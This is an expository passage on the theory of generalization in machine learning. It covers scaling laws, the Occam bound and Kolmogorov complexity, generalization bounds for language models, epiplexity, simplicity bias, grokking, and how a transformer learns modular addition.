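The Random Hierarchy Model is a simple case of a context-free grammar, a system of rules that expand a symbol in the same way wherever it occurs. Favero's doctoral thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), applies such grammars to diffusion models, which generate images or text by starting from noise and removing it step by step. For these models too, the number of examples needed to learn the grammar grows as a power of the input's length instead of exponentially. The theory also predicts an abrupt change at a certain stage of generation, and experiments on real images and text confirmed it. This supports the idea that images and text have parts within parts, but it does not mean that English follows a context-free grammar.

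In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) use two measurements of real text to predict how fast a language model improves with more data. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens (words or pieces of words) weakens as the distance between them grows. The second is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the model uses more of the preceding text.

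A rough calculation shows how these could determine the exponent. Suppose the correlation between tokens k places apart falls as k^(−b). In a text of P tokens, chance alone produces correlations of about P^(−1/2), so a model can detect real ones only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2b)). Suppose also that the error of a model using the last k tokens exceeds the lowest possible error by an amount proportional to k^(−c). The excess error then falls as P^(−c/(2b)). With b = 1 and c = 1/2, for example, halving the excess error takes sixteen times as much text. As in the Random Hierarchy Model, more data helps because it makes weaker correlations detectable.

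Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues report that their predictions closely match the measured exponents, with no parameters adjusted to fit. They trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. Both datasets are tiny compared with those used to train commercial language models, so the theory still needs testing at commercial scale. One clear advantage over an explanation based on intrinsic dimension is that researchers can measure both quantities it relies on directly in the text.

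Other recent work connects scaling laws to older laws about vocabulary. According to Zipf's law, the second most common word in a text occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. According to Heaps' law, new words keep appearing as a text gets longer, but at a falling rate. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) reasons from these laws to the scaling laws of language models. De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, studies grammars with random rules and finds that typical ones reproduce such statistical laws. Comparing these grammars with real texts gives estimates of the grammar's parameters for real languages. But if typical random grammars all produce these laws, finding the laws in a text reveals little about its particular grammar.

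### Where the structure comes from

Researchers disagree about why so many tasks have this kind of structure. Lin and colleagues attribute it to physics, because interactions in nature are mostly local and large things form in stages from smaller ones. In their example, the standard model of particle physics, which has 32 parameters, determines in principle the probability of every possible image of a galaxy.

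Poggio and colleagues find this unsatisfactory. They argue that it is misleading to call an image compositional, because the property belongs to the question asked about the image. Someone could ask an easy question or a hopeless one about the same photographs. Local rules also do not guarantee simple behaviour. In the Game of Life, each square of a grid follows a simple rule that involves only its neighbours, yet the grid can carry out any computation. In their view, no one has proved that local physics leads to questions that can be answered in local steps.

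Physics explains even less about language. Lin and colleagues expect text and music to be more complex than data from simple physical systems, but still much closer to the natural data that inspired them than to random data. This resemblance to natural data is plausible for the content of a description, since a story about a cat has to fit some facts about cats. It is harder to see how physics would account for grammar, which has no obvious counterpart in the physical world.

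Poggio and colleagues conjecture that the structure comes from the brain, and apply this idea to several but not all computations on images. A neuron has too few connections to take in a whole image at once, so the brain has to combine local results in stages. Evolution would have kept such methods because they solved enough of the problems that mattered for survival. People would then tend to ask questions that suit these methods and to produce language with the same layered form. This is the most direct of the explanations for language, since brains both produce and interpret it. But it cannot explain every success of deep networks, because Danhofer and colleagues count protein structure prediction among them, and proteins do not fold according to the wiring of the cortex.

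In later work, Poggio looks for the source of this structure in computation itself. A function is compositionally sparse if it can be built from small functions, each with only a few inputs, whose number grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Danhofer and colleagues prove that this is true of every efficiently computable function, meaning one whose computing time also grows no faster than such a power. It is true because any such function can be computed by a circuit of simple gates, each with only a few inputs.

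*A Perspective* (Poggio 2026) uses this idea to argue about which abilities computers can acquire most easily. Language and reasoning show clear signs of hierarchy, so they are good candidates for efficient computation. Emotions and drives may depend on processes that interact too closely to separate into small steps. If so, conversation could be easier for a computer to imitate than some of the much older functions of the brain. But nobody knows whether all the brain's functions are efficiently computable. Poggio also points out that every function an AI system computes must be efficiently computable, because the system runs on a digital computer. This is true of the answers a model gives, but it does not show that the correct answers are efficiently computable.

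Compositional sparsity is also too broad a property to explain learning by itself. Encryption is efficiently computable, but its outputs are meant to look random to anyone without the key. A 1986 result by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali implies that if a certain kind of secure encryption is possible, no efficient method can learn all efficiently computable functions from inputs and outputs alone. Danhofer and colleagues cite this result and conclude that sparsity makes a compact model possible but does not ensure that a learner can find it.

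Danhofer and colleagues argue that a learner can acquire any efficiently computable function if given training data for each of the small functions that make it up. Language may be easier to learn than its complexity suggests because people often write down the intermediate steps of their reasoning as well as their conclusions. For example, completing the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" requires knowing that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Danhofer and colleagues cite evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, represents "Texas" internally before it answers "Austin". A model that combines facts in this way could answer the question even if the two facts appeared only in separate training texts.

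## From a short rule to a number of examples

In the Random Hierarchy Model, 192 rules determined a table of 16.8 million rows. A short list of rules also limits how many examples a learner needs, because there are few such lists and examples quickly eliminate the wrong ones. A proof of a few lines quantifies this limit.

### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

The description length of a rule is the number of bits needed to write it in a fixed language, such as a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a bit string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million 0s has low complexity because one line of code can print it. Switching to another programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, which is the length of a program that translates between the two languages.

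Most strings, like random labelings, have no description much shorter than themselves. At most one in 512 has a description shorter by ten bits or more.

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, but compressing a string gives an upper limit on its complexity. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes, including the program that unpacks it. After they shuffled the data at random, the same method could compress it only to 836.7 megabytes, which shows that much of the saving came from the order of the text.

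The outputs of a table, written one after another, also form a string. A small circuit that computes the table is a compressed version of this string, as Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) describe it in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*. One can read any row from the circuit without unpacking the others.

### The Occam bound

Suppose some K-bit rule gives the correct output on every row, and the learner finds a K-bit rule that agrees with all n of its training examples. The examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the cases on which the rule will be used. The learner's rule may still differ from the true one, but we can bound its error in four steps.

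1. Call a rule bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad rule gets a random example right with a probability below 1 − ε.
2. It therefore gets all n examples right with a probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn).
3. There are at most 2^K rules of K bits, so the probability that any bad rule survives is at most 2^K × e^(−εn).
4. This probability is at most δ if

n ≥ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

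Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved this result in 1987. It is known as the Occam bound, after the principle of preferring simple explanations.

For a rule of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of code, with ε and δ both set to 0.01, the formula gives about 69,800 examples. There are about 10^301 rules of this length, but a bad one fits that many examples with a probability of only about 10^−303. With 99% confidence, any 1,000-bit rule that fits the examples is therefore right at least 99% of the time on new inputs.

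The number of rows does not appear in the formula. If the inputs have 100 bits, the table has 2^100 rows, or about 10^30, but 69,800 examples are still enough. Doubling the number of candidate rules adds one bit to K, which requires only 69 more examples.

The bound is useless for an arbitrary table. If the inputs have 20 bits and the outputs follow no pattern, the shortest description is usually the list of outputs, which takes 2^20 = 1,048,576 bits. The formula requires about 72.7 million examples, 69 times the number of rows. At the same ε and δ, it requires fewer examples than rows only if the rule is shorter than about 15,100 bits, or 1.4% of the table.

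The learner does not have to know K in advance. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives a version for rules of different lengths. It assumes that no description is the beginning of another, so the values of 2^(−length) for all rules add up to at most 1 (the Kraft inequality). Each rule can then be assigned δ × 2^(−length) of the allowed failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all n examples has an error of at most (length × ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. A learner that picks the shortest fitting rule never picks one longer than the true rule, so it does as well as if it had known the true length.

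The language used to describe rules has to be fixed before anyone sees the data. Otherwise, someone could find a rule that fits the data and then invent a language that gives that rule a one-bit name.

If the rule makes some mistakes on the training data, the guarantee is weaker. Goldblum and colleagues bound the gap between the true error and the training error by √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). For a 1,000-bit rule, keeping this gap below one percentage point takes about 3.5 million examples instead of 69,800.

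Even this weaker bound is useful when K is small. Goldblum and colleagues imagine a developer who tries 100 million models on 20,000 validation examples and keeps the best. Specifying one of 100 million models takes only 27 bits, and they calculate a more than 99% probability that the chosen model's error on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its validation error.

### Why the number of parameters is not the description length

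A network with a million 32-bit parameters takes up 32 million bits. If that were its description length, the Occam bound would require more than two billion examples. But the number of stored bits is only an upper limit on the description length. For example, if all the parameters had the same value, one number would describe them all.

Goldblum and colleagues shortened the descriptions of their networks by limiting how many numbers training could adjust. They started from random parameters, which a program can regenerate from a short seed. Training adjusted between 250 and 5,000 numbers, which a fixed random formula converted into changes to all the parameters. At four bits each, 2,000 numbers take 8,000 bits, however large the network is. The code for the network and for unpacking it added about 2.5 kilobytes, or 20,000 bits.

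The mismatch also goes the other way, since a single parameter with a million digits can store a large table. Yet a parameter with endless digits is not always a problem. Suppose a learner must decide whether points lie inside an unknown rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides. The exact positions of the sides may have no finite description. The learner can keep just the leftmost, rightmost, lowest and highest of the points labelled "inside" and draw the smallest rectangle that contains them, which agrees with every example. Goldberg and colleagues give a bound for such cases that depends on the number of examples kept and any extra bits. With four kept examples and ε = δ = 0.01, the bound requires about 3,400 examples in all.

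### Compressing the labels

The proof about random labels relied on the fact that a model which predicts labels well also gives a short description of them. To see how short, suppose a sender and a receiver both have the inputs, and the sender wants to transmit the labels. If the model gives the correct label a probability p, a standard method called arithmetic coding needs about log₂(1/p) bits for it, so confident correct predictions cost almost nothing. The sender also has to transmit the model. For n examples, Goldblum and colleagues derive

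K(labels | inputs) / n ≤ cross-entropy / ln 2 + (K + 2 log₂ K + c) / n.

The left side is the length per example of the shortest program that produces the labels from the inputs. On the right, K is the description length of the model and c is a small constant.

For example, 50,000 labels from ten equally common classes take about 166,000 bits to encode without a model. A model with a cross-entropy of 0.1 nats per label reduces them to about 7,200 bits. If the model itself takes 40,000 bits, the total is about 47,000, less than a third of the original. Random labels would almost never allow such a saving.

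Goldblum and colleagues found that, on real data, small networks compressed the labels of most of the tabular datasets they tried well below the size of the plain encoding, and convolutional networks did the same for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The compressed sizes included the parameters and the code.

They then tested whether this depended on matching the network to the data. They took tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each column into a pixel and trained a small convolutional network on the resulting images. Neighbouring pixels were not meaningfully related, so the network's bias towards local patterns did not help. The network still generalized well, and the bound calculated from its compressed size was close to its test error.

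### Bounds for language models

For a long time, such bounds were vacuous for large networks, meaning they guaranteed nothing better than guessing. A language model with a billion 16-bit parameters takes up 16 billion bits. If it is trained on ten million documents, that is 1,600 bits per document.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained large language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. The bounds covered models with nearly a billion parameters, trained in a way that kept their descriptions extremely short. The loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct next token a probability close to zero. They dealt with this by smoothing the predictions so that no token's probability gets too small. Larger models were more compressible than smaller ones and had better bounds.

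Those bounds applied to the compressed models, which wrote poor text. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, could use much milder compression because they counted tokens instead of documents. Tokens in a text are not independent, so the simple proof above does not apply. They instead used martingale theory to compare the loss on each token with the loss expected given the text before it. This gave bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters and writes good text. However, the guarantee is weaker because it covers how the training texts might have continued, not entirely new documents.

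Developers usually enlarge the model and the dataset together, because a roughly constant number of tokens per parameter gives the best results for a given amount of computation. With 20 tokens per parameter and four bits to store each parameter, storing the model takes 0.2 bits per training token, whatever its size. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) shows that the bound still improves as models grow, because the loss varies less from token to token and larger models lose less accuracy when their parameters are rounded to a few bits.

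Rounding still uses bits for every parameter, so it cannot explain why a larger model often does better on the same data. *Requential Coding* (2026) describes the training process instead of the finished parameters. A "student" network learns from text that a "teacher" network generates, and the description only has to record which text the student saw. When the two networks make similar predictions, the student's predictions already specify most of that text, so the description needs few extra bits. For models trained on the same two billion tokens, these bounds improved with model size, as did the test loss. Bounds based on rounding were competitive only for small models trained on unusually large amounts of data.

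*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the same approach to further training, in which an existing model learns from automatically checked answers. It counts only the bits that describe the change to the model, so the result covers what the model gained from the new training but does not explain how it acquired its earlier abilities.

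### When a program cannot be a table

Description length also helps distinguish a rule from a table. A plain table stores a separate answer for each row, which takes at least one bit per row. If a program of 1,000 bits gives correct yes-or-no answers to 2,000 different inputs, it cannot be storing every answer separately, so it must contain something that connects some rows with others. By this standard, even the seven-piece chess tablebases are not plain tables, because they use less than one bit per position.

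This does not show that the program computes the intended function, since it might give a wrong answer on the next input. The program may also contain a table. For example, a program that gives the weekday of any date can calculate a remainder and use it to look up one of seven names.

### Short rules that no efficient learner can find

The Occam bound assumes that the learner has found a short rule that fits. It puts no limit on how long the search takes.

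The search is quick for some kinds of rule. A linear threshold function adds up weighted inputs and outputs yes if the total is high enough. With 100 input bits there are at most 2^10,000 such functions, so 10,000 bits are enough to identify any one of them, and the bound gives about 694,000 examples at ε = δ = 0.01. Goldberg and colleagues point out that linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of inequalities, takes a reasonable time to find a function that fits the examples.

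Now suppose a cipher with a secret 256-bit key fills in the table, and the program and key together also take 10,000 bits. The bound is again about 694,000 examples. Any rule of that length that fits them is almost certainly right at least 99% of the time. But trying every key would take up to 2^256 (about 10^77) attempts, and if the cipher is secure, no efficient method does noticeably better than guessing.

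A pseudorandom generator does the same for a single string. It turns a short random seed into a long output that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. The output has low Kolmogorov complexity, but an efficient learner can't make use of this. Such generators are only conjectured to exist, though most of modern cryptography depends on the conjecture. Goldberg and colleagues note that if it is true, no efficient program can reliably tell whether a string has a short description that also runs quickly.

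### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that takes the learner's limited computation into account. Consider all programs that assign probabilities to possible datasets and run within a time limit T. For each one, add the length of the program to the average number of bits it needs to encode the data. Let P* be the program with the smallest total. The measure splits this total into two parts:

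- Epiplexity is the length of P*. It represents the structure that a learner with this time limit can extract.
- Time-bounded entropy is the number of bits that P* needs for the data. It represents what remains unpredictable to that learner.

Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign equal probabilities to all outcomes. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a pseudorandom generator, like coin tosses, has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. For a million bits made from a 256-bit seed, the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and the epiplexity is close to a small constant.

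Finzi and colleagues' experiments with cellular automata show how differently rules of the same length can behave. Each automaton they used is a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight combinations of three values, so eight bits specify the whole rule. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps. The full table for each automaton has 2^64 entries, one for each starting row, and a few lines of code can compute all of them.

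| Automaton | What happened in training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 15 | The model quickly learned to predict the result | Low | Low |
| Rule 30 | The model made no progress | Low | High |
| Rule 54 | The model kept improving slowly | High | Medium |

The failure on rule 30 partly reflects the kind of network used. Updating 64 cells 48 times takes only 3,072 small steps, but the model had to give the final row directly. In another experiment, with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues let a model write out the intermediate rows. This model did worse than one that predicted the result directly until it reached a certain amount of computation, when it suddenly did better. The measured epiplexity also dropped at that point, probably because the model had learned to apply the simple rule step by step. With less computation, a model has to learn a larger collection of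 approximate patterns.

Nobody can search through all programs, so researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler estimate, called the prequential estimate, is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If a model's loss averages two bits per token above its final level for ten million tokens and then stays flat, the estimate is 20 million bits, whatever the number of parameters. The alternative is the teacher-and-student method from *Requential Coding*, which gives an actual description of the model but usually takes two to ten times as long. The prequential estimate is typically several times larger, though the two mostly rank datasets in a similar order.

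Finzi and colleagues call the prequential estimate a heuristic, because subtracting one upper limit from another does not give an upper limit. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) has since proved that the area can serve as an upper limit on a kind of description length. This length is relative to the distribution of parameters that the training procedure tends to produce on the given inputs, so it is not the length of an ordinary program. The result therefore does not remove every objection to the estimate.

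By this measure, web text had more epiplexity than chess games, and small photographs had the least. More than 99% of the information in the photographs was random detail, such as the exact values of individual pixels. Finzi and colleagues suggest that text's higher epiplexity helps explain why training on it improves performance on so many other tasks.

Another experiment trained models on the same chess games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, which a program can work out by following the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to infer how the game had reached it. The second format was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training, both models solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the one trained on the second format was much better at judging which side was ahead.

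Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular new task. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model has absorbed, but that structure may be irrelevant to the task. The equal scores on chess puzzles show that the extra structure does not always help.

### Average error and correctness on every row

An exhaustive table is right on every row, while the Occam bound limits only the average error. On a table of 2^100 equally likely rows, an error rate of 1% means about 10^28 wrong answers.

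In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) consider this a serious defect for tasks that require reasoning, because a single wrong step can ruin a proof or a tax calculation. They argue that developers should aim for exact learning, which judges a model by its error on the worst possible input. This is equivalent to requiring a low average error under every possible distribution of inputs. Exact learning would also spare developers from deciding which failures are acceptable.

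They cite experiments in which networks learned to add or multiply long numbers but never did so perfectly on numbers longer than those in training. In another study, networks solved simple logic problems perfectly on new examples from the training distribution but did no better than chance on examples from a different distribution, although a network of that type could represent the correct method. Their examples of failures in language models are from 2025 or earlier. They acknowledge that newer models often fix reported failures, but say people keep finding similar ones.

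György and colleagues accept that exactness is impossible when data alone defines the right answer, as in image or speech recognition. No complete set of rules determines whether a blurred photograph shows a cat. For such tasks, low average error over the inputs that occur in use is a reasonable goal, and the four premises imply no more than that.

Where rules determine the answer, a learner can sometimes recover every row from a finite dataset. Suppose all 2^100 rows are equally likely, and the correct output indicates whether some unknown selection of the 100 input bits contains an odd number of 1s. There are 2^100 possible selections, and any two give different answers on exactly half of the rows, so each random example eliminates a wrong selection with probability 1/2. After 107 examples, the chance that any wrong selection remains is below 1%. If none remains, a learner that solves the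 resulting equations recovers the whole table. This argument relies on what is known about the candidate rules. The Occam bound alone is a poor way to show exact recovery, because excluding even one wrong row means setting ε below 2^(−100), and the bound then requires more examples than there are rows.

This works because none of the wrong candidates is nearly right. If the list also included a rule that differed from the true one on a single row, the learner would almost certainly never see the example that distinguishes the two. The method must also suit the task. György and colleagues prove that standard learners can miss the exact rule even for simple linear classifiers, unless developers carefully tailor the learner and the training distribution or supply an enormous number of examples.

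## Why a learner finds the rule instead of storing the examples

The Occam bound covers a learner that has found a short rule. A large neural network can also fit its training data by storing the answer to every example, without working out anything about the remaining rows. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that standard networks easily do this when there is no rule to find.

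"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" reports an experiment that replaced all the training labels in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with random ones. A convolutional network with 1.65 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training photographs, but it got only 9.78% of new photographs right, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training and got 85.75% of the new photographs right. Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

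The network had plenty of room to store the labels. Its parameters, at 32 bits each, hold about 53 million bits, and the 50,000 labels take only 166,000. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a simple network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labels for n examples of d numbers each. For 50,000 photographs of 3,072 numbers each, 103,072 parameters are enough.

Since the network can store arbitrary labels, its good result on true labels must depend on which of the many fitting functions it learns. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the experiment counts against another explanation, that training can reach only a small part of what the network could represent, because a learner with that limit would have failed to fit the random labels.

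### Preferences among rules that fit

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner choose one rule over another when both fit the training data. It can be a restriction, as in the eight-row example, where the learner considered only six tables. It can also be a preference, which leaves every table possible but makes training much more likely to produce some than others. Large networks rely mostly on preference.

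Part of the preference comes from the network's design. Zhang and colleagues trained three networks on the true CIFAR-10 labels without any of the usual aids to generalization, and all three fitted the training photographs perfectly. On new photographs, the convolutional network mentioned above got 85.75% right, an older convolutional design got 76.07%, and a network without convolutions got 52.39%. All three had the same training rows and training accuracy, so the gap of 33 percentage points between the best and worst reflects how they filled in the rest of the table.

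The training procedure also favors some solutions over others. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by parameters u and v and adds the results, and its only training example has the inputs (1, 1) and the output 2. Any u and v that add up to 2 will fit, including (2, 0) and (10, −8). Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each parameter in proportion to its input. Starting from zero, it therefore raises u and v equally and stops at (1, 1), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. The choice of solution affects the output for new inputs. For the input (1, 0), the solutions (1, 1), (2, 0) and (10, −8) give 1, 2 and 10.

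Zhang and colleagues point out that gradient descent always finds such a small solution for linear models like this one. They add that this does not explain why some network designs generalize better than others.

Developers can strengthen the preference for small parameters with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. A parameter then stays large only if fitting the data keeps enlarging it. Weight decay had a minor effect in tests on photographs. Without it, the first convolutional network's accuracy on new photographs fell from 86.03% to 85.75%, and the older design's fell from 77.36% to 76.07%, so most of their ability to generalize must have come from something else.

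### Random networks favour simple tables

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) measured the preference directly in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, using tables with seven-bit inputs and one-bit outputs. Such a table has 128 rows, so its output column is a string of 128 bits, and there are 2^128 possible columns. They gave a network random parameters 100 million times and recorded which column it computed before any training. They measured how well each column compressed, as a stand-in for its Kolmogorov complexity. The probability of a column fell exponentially as its complexity rose.

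A preference for simple columns has to be very strong to have any effect, because complex columns are so numerous. About 2^K columns have complexity K. If a random network computes each of them with a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity is equally likely. If the probability is instead proportional to 2^(−K/2), the network is 2^40, or about a trillion, times as likely to compute some column of complexity 100 as some column of complexity 20.

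Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of the preference by drawing the starting parameters from a narrower or wider range. With the narrow range, the two factors nearly cancelled. With the wide range, the simplest columns were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average column, but the network produced complex columns far more often.

They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 rows until neither made errors on those rows, and tested them on the other 64. The hidden rows can be filled in 2^64 ways, about 1.8 × 10^19. A learner that picked one of these ways at random did no better than chance. When the true column was simple, both networks beat that learner, and the one with the stronger preference made far fewer errors. It usually settled on a column simpler than the true one, while the other network usually settled on one that was more complex. When the true column was very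 complex, both networks did poorly.

This is better evidence than a comparison between unrelated networks, because the experimenters changed the preference while keeping the design and data the same. A wider range of starting parameters might also affect training in other ways. But Mingard and colleagues could predict the main trends in what the trained networks learned by combining how often untrained networks produced columns of each complexity with how well such columns fitted the data.

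In another test, they gave the learners 100 rows and discarded every solution above a chosen complexity. As they raised this limit beyond the complexity of the true column, the random learner's errors grew in proportion to the limit, as one would expect from the Occam bound. The errors of the network with the strong preference hardly changed. It could represent the complex columns but almost never chose them, so adding more of them did little harm. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, concludes that the preference exactly offsets the growth in the number of functions with complexity.

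Language models show a similar bias toward simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues had untrained GPT-2 models, with random parameters, generate strings of ten symbols, and measured each string's complexity by the length of its repeating block. A string of ten 0s has complexity 1, and one that alternates between 0 and 1 has complexity 2. Simple strings were exponentially more common than complex ones, and training the models on text strengthened this bias.

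A test of GPT-3, after it had been trained, used number sequences produced by short formulas. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 when i starts at 0. The probability that the model assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it. The largest version of the model favoured simple sequences more than much smaller versions did.

Goldblum and colleagues attribute most of this kind of bias to network design rather than to the training method. Mingard and colleagues cite supporting evidence that drawing random parameters until a network happens to fit the data gives roughly the same functions as training it. However, the details of training matter a great deal on small tables of arithmetic.

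### Filling in a table of arithmetic

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on part of a complete table and tested them on the rest. Most of their tables used arithmetic modulo 97, which keeps only the remainder after division by 97, so 90 + 10 is 3. The addition table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 rows, one for each pair of numbers.

The network received each number as its own arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 4 comes after 3, or even that the symbols stood for numbers. It could learn what a symbol meant only from the rows containing that symbol. The researchers compare the task to solving a sudoku. They used a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with about 400,000 parameters.

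In one run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 and got nearly all the training rows right in fewer than 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the hidden rows stayed close to chance until about 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only after almost a million. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalization "grokking". They chose these settings to make the delay as clear as possible, but delays were typical whenever the dataset was close to the smallest from which the network generalized. With more data, accuracy on training and hidden rows rose together.

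A network can store the examples at first and find the rule later, without seeing any new data. With less data, it takes longer to find the rule. Power and colleagues measured this on a table of permutations. There are 120 ways to reorder five objects, and doing two reorderings in a row is equivalent to doing a single one, so a table with a row for each pair has 14,400 rows. When the network trained on 25 to 30% of the rows, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to reach 99% accuracy on the hidden rows by 40 to 50%. If this means 1% of the whole table, going from 30% to 25% makes that time five to eight times as long. Fitting the training rows did not take longer with less data.

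On the same table, weight decay had a much larger effect than it did on photographs. Training with it needed less than half as many examples as training with most of the other changes the researchers tried. Adding random noise to the training steps also helped. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, had to stay within a range of about a factor of ten.

The amount of data needed also depended on the operation. Addition needed less than subtraction, probably because x + y equals y + x. A learner that uses this symmetry has only 4,753 different sums to learn instead of 9,409. Power and colleagues think the advantage may be partly specific to transformers, which can easily ignore the order of their inputs.

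Subtraction and division needed about the same amount of data, even though people find division harder. When the symbols are arbitrary, multiplying the nonzero numbers modulo 97 is the same task as adding modulo 96. For example, modulo 5, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are 2^0, 2^1, 2^2 and 2^3, so one can multiply them by adding the exponents modulo 4. Replacing each number with its exponent turns the multiplication table into an addition table, and it turns division into subtraction in the same way.

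### A short formula the network did not find

The network never learned the table for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within its limit of 100,000 training steps, even when it saw 95% of the rows (about 8,939) and had only 470 left to fill in. It memorized the training rows as if the outputs had been random.

The table is far from random by the measure of the previous section. The formula takes ten characters, or 80 bits, and a list of which symbol stands for which number takes about 505 bits. Their total is less than 1% of the size of the output column, which takes roughly 62,100 bits. The meaningless symbols cannot be the whole difficulty, because the network learned addition, which uses them too.

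Power and colleagues do not identify the cause. They found that less symmetrical operations generally required more data, but the network did learn some awkward ones, including a rule that divides when y is odd and subtracts when y is even. A longer run might also have succeeded, since the division run needed almost a million steps. The result still shows that a network that readily learns some short formulas can have trouble finding others, so a rule that a person can write briefly is not necessarily one that a network learns easily.

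### How a network adds two numbers

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a network had learned to complete such a table. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 using 30% of the 12,769 rows, then examined its parameters and found that it treated numbers as angles on a circle. With the simplest choice of angle, each unit is 1/113 of a full turn, or about 3.19 degrees. The method works as follows.

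1. The network converts each input number a into the cosine and sine of its angle, w × a, where w is the angle for one unit.
2. It adds the two angles using the identity cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) and the matching identity for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1, its highest value, only when c is the correct answer.
4. It chooses the answer with the highest score.

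For example, 100 becomes 318.6 degrees and 50 becomes 159.3 degrees. They add up to 477.9 degrees, which is 117.9 degrees past a full turn. That is the angle for 37, which is 100 + 50 modulo 113. A full turn brings the angle back to its starting point, so adding the angles gives the remainder without a separate step.

With only this angle, the correct answer would barely stand out, because it scores 1 and the numbers next to it score 0.998. So the network used five different angles, which were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times the basic one, and added up the scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2. The cosines and sines of all 113 numbers for these five angles come to 1,130 values, which are enough to fill in 12,769 rows.

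To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. Removing the contribution of any one of the five angles made the errors much larger. Keeping only those five contributions reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was mostly noise. Networks with other random starting parameters used different angles but the same method.

### What happens during the delay

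Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could see how it developed during training. At each stage, they removed the contributions of the five angles and measured how much worse the network did on its training rows. If the network relied only on stored answers, the removal would have little effect.

During the first 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training rows, the network stored the answers. From then until about epoch 9,400, removing the angles did more and more damage, which showed that the network was coming to rely on them. It still did poorly on the hidden rows because the stored answers interfered. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed most of the stored answers, and accuracy on the hidden rows jumped to nearly 100%. The rule had developed gradually, well before that jump.

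Weight decay favours the rule because the rule fits the training rows with smaller parameters than stored answers do. This advantage should grow with the number of training rows, since each extra row is another answer to store, while the rule stays the same size. Nanda and colleagues suggest that this is why networks failed on a smaller table, for addition modulo 53, until the researchers made weight decay five times stronger.

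In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks found the rule only with weight decay or some other method of discouraging memorization. But the division run by Power and colleagues succeeded without weight decay. One difference is that it used a small random batch of rows at each step, while Nanda and colleagues used all the training rows every time. The noise from random batches may also encourage generalization, as noise did in Power and colleagues' other tests.

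### How much of the table a network needs

Nanda and colleagues also varied the size of the table and the share of rows used for training. These are their results for one-layer transformers with the standard strength of weight decay.

| Modulus | Rows in the table | Share used for training | Result on the hidden rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 2,809 | 30% | Never generalized |
| 113 | 12,769 | 10% or 20% | Did not generalize within 40,000 epochs |
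| 113 | 12,769 | 30% to 50% | Generalized after a delay |
| 113 | 12,769 | 60% or more | Generalized at once |
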